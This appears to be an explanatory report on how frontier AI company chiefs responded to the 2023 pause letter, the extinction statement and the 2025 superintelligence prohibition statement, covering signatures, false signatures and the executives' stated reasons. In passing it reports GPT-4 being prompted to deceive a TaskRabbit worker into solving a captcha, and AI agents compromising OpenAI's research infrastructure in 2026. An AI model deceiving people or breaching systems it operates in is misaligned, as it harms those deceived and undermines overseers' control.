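# How frontier AI chief executives answered the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

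## What the three statements say and what they ask for

Two non-profit organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, published three public statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The pause letter, an open letter from March 2023, called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The extinction statement, a single sentence from May 2023, ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The prohibition statement, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several chief executives of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, but almost none signed either of the calls to stop. Readers need to know what each statement asked for to judge the executives'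 reasons and the slower pace of development that some of them endorsed in 2026.

### Frontier labs, training runs and GPT-4

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was the best known in early 2023, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic were others. Such a model is a computer program that runs on a very large set of numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. Engineers set those numbers through a training run, which lasts weeks or months. During the run, many chips process a body of data and adjust the numbers until the model's output fits it.

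Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one arithmetic step such as an addition. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-4, an update to the technology behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). The model accepted text and images and produced text. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) described it as less capable than people in many real-world situations but at human level on various professional and academic tests. It scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in around the bottom 10%. It still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

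OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, also describes the model's training. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in a document, using public and licensed data, and then used human feedback to steer its answers. The company found that the model's abilities came mainly from word prediction and that human feedback did not improve exam results. This matters for the pause letter because, if abilities arise mostly in the large initial training run, halting such runs would prevent most new abilities while allowing models already in use to keep working.

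### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks, organised the pause letter. Its staff wrote the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. These details come from the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments*, its answers to critics and journalists dated 31 March 2023.

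The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" at once, and to keep to this for "at least 6 months". It sets no maximum length for the pause.

The letter doesn't say how to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". When asked what the phrase meant, the Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. Elsewhere in the same answers it referred to models "larger" than GPT-4, though a model's size is only one of the factors that determine how much computation its training takes.

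A limit on compute would have had a practical advantage, because a company knows roughly how much computation it has planned before training starts but learns how well the model performs on exams only afterwards. There was also some evidence that compute predicts performance. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute, though it said some capabilities remained hard to predict. But compute is not the only source of progress. Inside Privacy also lists better algorithms and better data, and with enough of either a lab could in principle pass GPT-4 while staying under the limit. OpenAI's launch announcement also gives no figure for GPT-4's compute, so outsiders could not have used it to determine the threshold.

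The letter also calls for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". The Future of Life Institute described these companies as "a very small pool of actors" and said that the pause concerned only frontier runs by the largest development efforts. It did not extend to AI research in general or to products already on the market. The letter does not describe a method of verification. Tracking large pools of computing power, probably the most useful tool for the purpose, appears only as one of the governance systems that developers and policymakers still had to build. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter does not specify which governments, by what date or under what law.

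During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write and adopt shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. A system that followed the protocols was meant to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In parallel, developers were to help policymakers set up new regulators, auditing and certification, ways of marking AI-generated content, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. To support their timing, the signatories quoted OpenAI's earlier remark about limiting the growth of compute.

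The letter does not make completion of the protocols a condition for resuming training, although "at least" can be read to mean that the pause should last until they exist. A lab that restarted training after six months with no protocols in place would still have done what the central sentence asked. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the wider list of governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that companies would use the pause to coordinate, and cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for continuing.

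The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, but it became public a week later. Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, and Mathews (2023) wrote on 30 March, in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, that it had come out the day before. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, also dates his signature to 29 March. A press embargo probably explains the gap, but people shared the letter on social media early, and some added false names. One was that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An officer of the Future of Life Institute confirmed to Pirate Wires, for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that Altman's signature was fake.

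### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI through research and advocacy, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is one sentence of 22 words. According to it, reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity "should be a global priority", on a level with work against other dangers to whole societies, including pandemics and nuclear war.

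The Center for AI Safety's statement contains no request. "Should be a global priority" expresses a judgement about importance, but the statement doesn't specify who should act, what activity should stop or when. This fits the purpose the Center gave in a short introduction. It explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Common knowledge means that each of them knows that the others share the concern, and knows that the others know it too.

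The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes only slightly further. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that reducing the risk would "require global action" and compared the effort needed with past cooperation against nuclear war. He spoke of guardrails and institutions but did not propose a particular law, treaty or limit on training.

The sentence is therefore compatible with very different policies. Someone who wanted all frontier training to stop the next morning could sign it, and so could someone who thought the safest course was for a careful company to reach advanced AI before a careless one. When the prohibition statement appeared, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the new text built on earlier open letters, including its own from 2023, which it described as "acknowledging AI extinction risks". That description is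 accurate, since the signatories acknowledged a risk but left open what anyone should do about it.

### The prohibition statement

The Future of Life Institute published its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

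The pause letter asked for a halt to a defined kind of AI training for a limited time, whereas the 2025 statement asks for a prohibition that lasts until stated conditions are met. The pause would have applied to the next generation of models, which companies could have started to train within weeks. The prohibition concerns a level of ability that no system had reached in October 2025, so a lab could in principle go on training stronger models for some time without breaching it.

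It is hard to say at what point an AI system would breach the proposed prohibition, because the 2025 statement and its press release define superintelligence differently. The statement's preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The gap between "most" and "essentially all" could be several generations of models.

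The conditions for lifting the ban are just as open, because the statement does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or what share of the public would amount to strong buy-in. The institute published a poll of US adults with the launch. Hardin reported that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. The poll is evidence that superintelligence did not have strong public buy-in in 2025, but it does not establish what result would meet that condition.

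The statement also has no addressee. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, took it as an appeal to the leading labs to halt their pursuit of superintelligence. CBS News, in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, also described it as aimed at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. But Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, told the reporters that the aim was to stigmatise the race until "the U.S. government just steps in". On his account, a government would impose the prohibition on the companies. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

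In a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, which Shapira hosted as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark described what this might look like. Ball objected that a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence, which would probably cover many useful systems. He also argued that a ban would be circular, because researchers have to build at least large parts of such a system to find out whether it is safe, and under a ban only a specially approved group could do so. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. A regulator comparable to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, would set safety standards, and a company would have to satisfy independent experts that its system met them. He also offered nuclear reactor licensing as a model, since a company must calculate the risk of a meltdown before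 it gets permission to build a reactor.

Ball called this a licensing regime, and Tegmark did not disagree. It partly solves the problem of definition, because the regulator would test for harms such as loss of control and would not have to decide whether a system counted as superintelligent. It does less to resolve the circularity, since the evidence would still have to come from somewhere. A panel of experts could stand in for scientific consensus, but it is not obvious how its approval would show public buy-in. This is also Tegmark's reading, and people who signed the 30-word statement did not endorse any particular design for a regulator.

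The public launch took place on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* has that date, and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) appeared the same day. The institute's list of open letters instead has 22 September 2025, which may be the day the institute began collecting signatures, or a mistake. The web version of the press release is dated 27 March 2026, although its first sentence places the launch "today".

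### The three texts compared

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Prohibition statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser and public release | Future of Life Institute, 29 March 2023 | Center for AI Safety, 30 May 2023 | Future of Life Institute, 22 October 2025 |
| Addressee | All AI labs, then governments | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| What must stop | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing | Development of superintelligence |
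| For how long | At least six months | Does not apply | No fixed period |
| What ends it | No stated condition | Does not apply | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, together with strong public buy-in |
| Enforcer | The labs themselves, in a verifiable way; governments if the labs do not act quickly | None | None in the text; Tegmark looks to the US government |
| What a signatory promises to do | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

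The last row matters most for a chief executive. Frontier labs could have promised to act whatever others do (a unilateral commitment) or to act if others do the same (a conditional commitment). None of the three texts contains either promise. Their signatories call on others to act, call for a measure or state a priority.

An individual's signature also does not bind their employer. The printed version of the pause letter names three DeepMind research scientists, with their employer, in the Future of Life Institute's sample of prominent signatories, but DeepMind took on no obligation through them. A chief executive has more power to turn an opinion into company policy, but would still have had to do so separately. Organisations could endorse the prohibition statement too, and the institute's sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, includes a template for people signing on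 behalf of one. Even then, the organisation would be endorsing a call for a ban, with no duty to stop work before the ban existed. The pause letter came closer to requiring something of a frontier lab, because it asked labs to act immediately, without waiting for a law. CBS News reported that none of the major AI companies did so.

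## Which chief executives signed and which did not

Five of the ten AI executives in the table signed the extinction statement, two signed the pause letter and two signed the prohibition statement. Emad Mostaque was the only one to sign all three. He ran Stability AI in 2023 but had left by the time of the prohibition statement.

"Did not sign" means that the organisers or journalists reported that the executive, or the company's leaders as a group, had not signed. "None known" means that the executive is not among the prominent signatories and nobody has reported a signature, though the name could appear further down a long list. The "did not sign" entries for the prohibition statement date from November 2025.

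| Executive | Company | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Prohibition statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Did not sign (false signatures) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | None known | Signed | Did not sign |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | None known | Signed | Did not sign |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | None known | None known | None known |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | None known | None known | None known |
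| Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection AI in 2023, later Microsoft | None known | Signed | None known |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | None known | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Elon Musk | xAI | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI in 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Zhang Peng | Zhipu, now Z.ai | None known | None known | Signed |

### The evidence for each statement

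Musk's and Mostaque's signatures on the pause letter are well documented. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, named both men on the day of release, and a Reuters reporter confirmed their signatures, according to Pirate Wires. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's early copy of the list, lists Musk third and Mostaque eighth. None of the other eight executives is among its first 237 names. The best-known signatories came first, so the head of Google or Microsoft would almost certainly have been among them had he signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* noted that the letter did not have many signatures from the leading labs.

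Musk signed the 2023 pause letter as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, with no mention of an AI company. He later said he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*.

The Center for AI Safety's press release on the extinction statement named Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as signatories. Its longer list of signatories also includes Suleyman and Mostaque. The list still gives the posts they held in 2023, so Suleyman appears under Inflection AI, not Microsoft.

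Musk did not sign this one, although he had warned about AI for years and his name led the coverage of the pause letter. The Next Web (2023) called him a "notable absentee" on the day of release, and his name is also missing from the Center's later list of several hundred people. That list does include two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu.

The press release also mentions executives from Microsoft and Google, which probably refers to people who worked under Nadella and Pichai rather than the two chief executives themselves. The list includes Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The Center reported that no leaders from Meta had signed, although its list includes a research scientist and a marketing director from the company. Zhang Peng is not on the list. The Ya-Qin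 Zhang near the top is a different person, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Most of the entries for the prohibition statement come from the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 count, which covered eight AI companies. The count left out Microsoft and included Google only through Google DeepMind, so it does not show whether Pichai, Nadella or Suleyman signed. But the institute's October 2025 newsletter, which gave examples of AI company executives who had signed, named only Mostaque and Zhang, whom it called Peng Zhang. The institute would have had strong reason to mention the head of Google or Microsoft if either had signed.

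### Refusals, company replies and silence

The executives who did not sign the pause letter refused in public and gave reasons, left the reply to a company spokesperson, or stayed silent.

Altman refused and gave reasons. Fortune (2023) reported that he had publicly criticised the letter by the time he signed the extinction statement, two months after the letter. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate different ways of making AI safer and referred him to an earlier company blog post. The spokesperson neither accepted nor rejected a pause, so the reply is poor evidence of what Amodei thought.

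OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn's article appeared on 29 March 2023, so Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Hassabis, whose lab belonged to Google, count as silent when the letter was released. Altman criticised it later. Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Zhang also appear to have been silent. Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly opposed the letter, but that does not show what Zuckerberg thought.

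The five who did not sign the extinction statement (Pichai, Nadella, Zuckerberg, Musk and Zhang) apparently gave no public explanation at the time. Those who did not sign the prohibition statement said nothing about it or objected to it.

When an executive refuses to sign and explains why, outsiders can examine the reasons. A spokesperson's reply at least shows that the company had noticed the request. Silence is much harder to interpret, because it could mean disagreement, legal caution or that nobody had asked the executive to sign. An executive who said nothing when a letter appeared may still discuss it in an interview a month or a year later.

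### False signatures on the pause letter

The false signature in Altman's name appeared on the pause letter at least twice. It first appeared near the top of the list while the letter was still under embargo, along with a fake signature from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Altman's name surprised Pirate Wires because he seemed to be calling on his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the Future of Life Institute, told the outlet that the institute had removed both fakes and tightened its checks as soon as it found out.

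The tighter checks did not stop false signatures at first. Altman's name returned after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared at the top of the list. Xi Jinping, China's president, and LeCun were also falsely listed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which cited the Guardian. LeCun's false signature was especially misleading because he disagreed with the letter.

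The Future of Life Institute then stopped displaying new names but kept collecting them. It explained in a notice on the page that its checks had to catch up with demand, and that it had directly verified the signatures near the top. The institute had evidently been publishing some names before confirming them. On 31 March it wrote that it had improved the process and that every name at the top was now genuine.

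The Future of Life Institute now checks every signature it publishes through email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a member of its vetting team. It labels a signature "verified" only if its staff have also been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared that they signed.

The Center for AI Safety avoided a similar episode with the extinction statement. It had confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, and it tells people on its form that their names will appear after a short delay. A screenshot of the pause letter's list from the first few days is weak evidence that a famous person signed, unless that person or the institute confirmed it separately.

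### Signatures from staff

Some employees of frontier labs signed the prohibition statement although their chief executives did not. The Future of Life Institute reported these figures in November 2025:

| Company | Signatures the institute counted |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 current staff, no corporate leaders |
| Google DeepMind | 5 current staff, no corporate leaders |
| OpenAI | 4 current staff, no corporate leaders |
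| Meta | None |
| xAI | None |
| DeepSeek | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | None |
| Z.ai | The chief executive, Zhang Peng |

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are Chinese developers. Zhang was the only serving head of any of the eight companies to sign, and his company was building AI models when he signed.

The institute's October newsletter also mentioned AI researchers from Meta among the signatories, but its November count included none. The November count covers only current staff, so the newsletter may have included former employees, or someone may have left Meta between the two dates.

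Fifteen employees across three leading labs is a very small number compared with the signatories of the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety lists more than 50 people from Google DeepMind, more than 25 from OpenAI and about 15 from Anthropic. Many of them were senior. Besides Dario Amodei, Anthropic's signatories included its president, Daniela Amodei, and four people listed as co-founders. OpenAI's included its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

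The comparison is rough because the extinction statement had been open for much longer and some people may have signed the prohibition statement without naming their employer. Still, the gap is large, and signing each statement would have meant something different inside a lab. An OpenAI employee who signed the extinction statement was publicly agreeing with Altman, while one who signed the prohibition statement was calling for a ban on what its preamble said many leading AI companies had set out to build.

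A few AI company staff also signed the pause letter. Besides the three DeepMind scientists, the blog's copy of the early list includes Christopher Reardon, who was head of design for responsible AI at Meta. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees signed a request for the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

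### What the signature totals measure

In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's website showed 31,810 signatures for the pause letter and 134,015 for the prohibition statement.

Nearly half of the signatures the prohibition statement had by August 2026 arrived in about the first ten days, when press coverage was heaviest. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at launch, and the institute announced more than 15,000 later the same day. The total had reached 32,214 when the blogger thezvi wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and almost 65,000 by the end of October.

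These totals count the people who came across a text, agreed with it enough to fill in a form and passed the organisers' checks. They depend heavily on publicity and on how the organisers count. At one point the Future of Life Institute displayed 71,390 signatures for the prohibition statement and noted that 5,000 came from one petition by the campaign group Ekō. The totals therefore do not show that the prohibition statement has four times as much support as the pause letter, although it has about four times as many signatures.

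The published signature counts for the pause letter also vary. A saved copy of the letter's page from 23 February 2026 shows 33,705 signatures, nearly 1,900 more than the institute displayed in August 2026. The institute may have removed invalid entries in between, but its list of open letters already showed the lower figure in February, so the two pages may have used different counts.

The signature totals also do not measure public opinion, because signatories choose themselves and people who disagree have no way to register it. The institute's poll of US adults is better evidence of public opinion, even though a poll needs far fewer participants than a petition.

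Job titles need similar caution as evidence of broad support from business leaders, because anyone who runs a company of any size can use the title of chief executive. By 31 March 2023 the institute was reporting that more than 1,800 chief executives had signed the pause letter. In the blog's copy of the early list, two people appear only as "CEO", with no company, and Craig Peters, the head of Getty Images, appears twice. Very few of the 1,800 could have paused a frontier training run, because very few companies could carry one out.

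## The objection that a six-month pause would not have made AI safer

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis were among the few people who could have stopped a frontier training run in 2023. All three gave reasons to doubt that a six-month pause would have made AI safer. Altman thought the pause letter targeted the wrong work. Amodei thought the models of the time were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. Hassabis thought chips and data centres would keep improving during a pause and make the restart more dangerous. Altman gave his reason within weeks of the letter. Amodei's and Hassabis's reasons appeared in print only in 2026, so they are weaker evidence of what the two men thought in 2023.

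### Altman's complaint about technical nuance

In March 2023 Altman told the Wall Street Journal that the letter was "preaching to the choir", meaning that OpenAI already took the dangers seriously. This is a weak reason not to sign, because a company that agrees with a request should find it easier to grant.

Altman gave a fuller answer on 13 April, by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed with "parts of the thrust" of the letter, Business Insider reported, and accepted that safety standards had to rise as AI became more capable. But he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He also complained that an earlier version had said OpenAI was already training GPT-5. He said it was not and would not "for some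 time". Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* quoted him as calling the letter "sort of silly" in that sense. He added that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter did not cover.

Altman's argument rests on two premises, that OpenAI had no training run for a pause to stop and that the nearer dangers came from what its engineers were adding to a finished model. Good evidence supports the second. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which connect GPT-4 to outside software. With them the model could act on a user's behalf and compile code as well as write it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). Plugins need no new frontier training run, so OpenAI could have released all of them during the pause without breaching it.

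The letter's signatories also asked developers to refocus their research on making "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" safer, more interpretable and more robust. But they proposed no limit on what a company could attach to such a system, and Altman was right about that gap.

The gap is a reason to widen the pause to cover additions to GPT-4, but Altman did not argue for that. If those additions were a larger worry than GPT-5, OpenAI could have offered to hold them back. Instead, it gave all paying ChatGPT users access to plugins in May 2023.

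Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the 22-word extinction statement, which Altman signed, was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. The comparison is a little unfair, because the extinction statement contained no request, so nobody needed to know exactly what it covered. A lab cannot comply with a pause unless it knows which training runs to stop.

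OpenAI's later experience supports Altman's suspicion that other work continues when one kind is halted. On 20 July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and restored it with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest deployment models for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* described the compute as having "moved rather than stopped". Chips freed by a 2023 pause would probably also have gone to other uses, including running and extending GPT-4.

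### OpenAI's sentence about limiting compute

Altman's own company, OpenAI, had already partly answered his question about where to pause. In February 2023, a month before the letter, it published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. The pause letter quotes the whole sentence and adds, "We agree. That point is now."

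OpenAI and the letter's signatories proposed different measures. A limit on the rate of growth would let labs keep training larger models each year, but in smaller steps. The signatories asked labs not to train models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI's sentence is closer to pacing, the slower development that several executives endorsed in 2026. It is also heavily qualified, since it says only that a limit "may" be important "at some point" and makes the limit depend on agreement among the leading developers.

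Even so, the sentence shows that OpenAI considered limiting compute sensible. Elsewhere in the post, the company called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, and thought major governments should have insight into runs above a certain scale. Altman could have answered the letter with a similar proposal.

The real disagreement was about timing, and OpenAI had not said what event or test result would show that the time had come. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blogger's response to the post, compared the company to an oil firm that promises to act on climate change at some unspecified later date and carries on as normal until then. The criticism is fair, because with no criterion OpenAI could have postponed the limit indefinitely without contradicting itself. Its best defence would have been that GPT-4 was still too weak to justify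 a limit, which is close to what Amodei argued three years later.

### What "more powerful than GPT-4" could have meant

Altman's criticism of the central demand's wording was stronger, since the letter set no compute threshold. But OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's training compute, size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Some of the nuance Altman found missing was therefore information his company had chosen not to publish. He could have given the compute figure to the institute, or to a government in confidence.

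A numerical limit on training compute would not have entirely stopped models from becoming more capable, because algorithms also improve. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Dario Amodei: The Adolescence of Technology* cited an estimate that better algorithms add the equivalent of a threefold increase in compute each year. At that rate, a lab that stayed at GPT-4's level of compute could after six months train a model that would previously have needed about 1.7 times (the square root of three) as much compute.

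Distillation creates another problem, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and give it abilities that its own training compute does not account for. Keep the Future Human, a later proposal for limits on AI, therefore adds the large model's compute to the small one's total. Its example limits are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. The second limit addresses part of what Altman said the letter had missed, because it applies to models in use.

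These rules still leave room for judgement. For instance, compute used to train discarded trial models does not count towards the total, so a lab and its inspectors could disagree about which runs were trials. But the rules are evidence that a workable definition was possible. The vagueness of "more powerful than GPT-4" was a good reason to negotiate a threshold before agreeing to a pause, but not to reject the idea.

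### What the labs trained and released from March to September 2023

A six-month pause starting when the letter was published would have run from 29 March to 29 September 2023. OpenAI appears not to have trained a successor to GPT-4 in that time. Altman told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, and in June he said "We are nowhere close to it", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

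The one contrary report came from the bank Morgan Stanley, which claimed in February 2023, based on Nvidia's chip sales, that GPT-5 was being trained. Sales figures are indirect evidence, so Altman's Senate testimony deserves more weight.

But his testimony was not a promise. A commenter on *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, another LessWrong page, observed that having no plans to train a model is different from planning not to train it. On 13 November, three days before the six months were up, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, though "working on" could mean preparation rather than training. The proposed pause would have ended six weeks earlier.

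OpenAI was also developing Arrakis, a model meant to run ChatGPT more cheaply. Fortune reported in October 2023 that Arrakis had fallen short of expectations and that the company had dropped it by mid-2023. A pause on more powerful systems would probably have allowed Arrakis, since OpenAI was aiming for efficiency.

Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Most comparisons at the time placed both below GPT-4, so the pause would probably have allowed them too. Of the projects known to have been under way at the three companies, the pause would most clearly have interrupted Gemini, Google's next model. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini, and The Decoder expected it to be the company's most powerful system to date. When Google announced the first version in December, it reported that the largest model beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it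 had used.

So the pause would have disrupted Google's work much more than OpenAI's. Altman suggested that the letter was pointless because OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but this also meant that he could have agreed to the pause with almost no change to OpenAI's plans. A public commitment would have turned a plan that only OpenAI's managers controlled into one that outsiders could check. It would also have given Google a reason to stop, though whether any lab can rely on its rivals to stop is a separate objection.

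As evidence of caution, Altman told the MIT audience that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. The delay also suggests that six months was long enough to do useful safety work on a trained model.

### Amodei's view that the models were too weak to study

Amodei does not accept that such work would have justified a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea of pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then". He questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared research on their alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions, to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

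By September 2026 he had come to think that slowing down was worthwhile, because current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His argument holds only if extra time is valuable mainly for alignment research and researchers cannot study a dangerous behaviour until some model is capable of it.

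OpenAI reported in a February 2023 post that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, which supports the second premise. But a pause would not have taken those models away. Researchers would have had six months to study GPT-4, and Altman said in April that work built on it raised "all sorts of safety issues that are important to address".

GPT-4 had also shown a limited form of deception. The Future of Life Institute cited OpenAI's safety documentation, which recorded that testers could prompt the model to trick a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a test meant to keep out machines. This was one staged episode, very different from the behaviour that worried Amodei in 2026, so it is better evidence against the strong claim that there was nothing to learn than against the weaker claim he made.

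An economic model makes the disagreement easier to state. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses the monthly hazard of an AI catastrophe as:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. Each addition to S reduces the hazard at every later level of capability, so research done during an early pause would keep reducing it after development resumed.

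The benefit of a pause depends on the safety yield, the amount that a month of research adds to S. Gan sets the yield at about 0.086 a month in the main scenario. Six extra months then add about 0.52 to S, which reduces the later hazard by about 40% (multiplying it by e^(−0.52), or about 0.60). If the yield were a tenth as large, the same six months would reduce the hazard by about 5%. Amodei is in effect arguing that the yield was close to zero in 2023.

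These percentages are only illustrations. Gan's scenario begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, which is far beyond GPT-4's abilities. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk, and Gan's estimate comes from fitting the model to other people's judgements about risk.

Research could also yield more as models improve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds a trade-off in this case, because waiting for the more informative research leaves the earlier period unprotected. The trade-off favours Amodei's view if GPT-4 and its immediate successors posed little danger of catastrophe, since waiting would then have carried little risk. This argument is the most convincing part of his retrospective judgement.

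His argument is much weaker against the letter's other proposals, such as shared safety protocols, audits and new regulators. An auditor can hire staff, agree on access to a lab and decide who receives the results without a deceptive model to study. Amodei's 2026 plan begins with a similar measure, placing outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's. He also values the time slower progress would give the public to deliberate, and people could have used such time in 2023 too.

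A defender of Amodei could answer that governments can set up regulators while labs keep training. That is true, and a pause was not strictly necessary for any item on the letter's list. The case for a pause is that rules written for one generation of models may be out of date before they take effect, and that companies in a race have little attention to spare for common standards. The institute admitted that six months would not have been enough, but hoped the pause would build political will. As an early sign of this, it cited UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, which had used the letter to press its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles, even though no lab had paused.

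### Hassabis and the compute overhang

Hassabis went further than Altman and Amodei, because he thought a pause could have made matters worse. "I didn't sign because a six-month moratorium doesn't help," he told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby (*The Infinity Machine*, 2026, ch. 18). He asked who would have stopped, since the whole world would have had to, and who would have monitored them.

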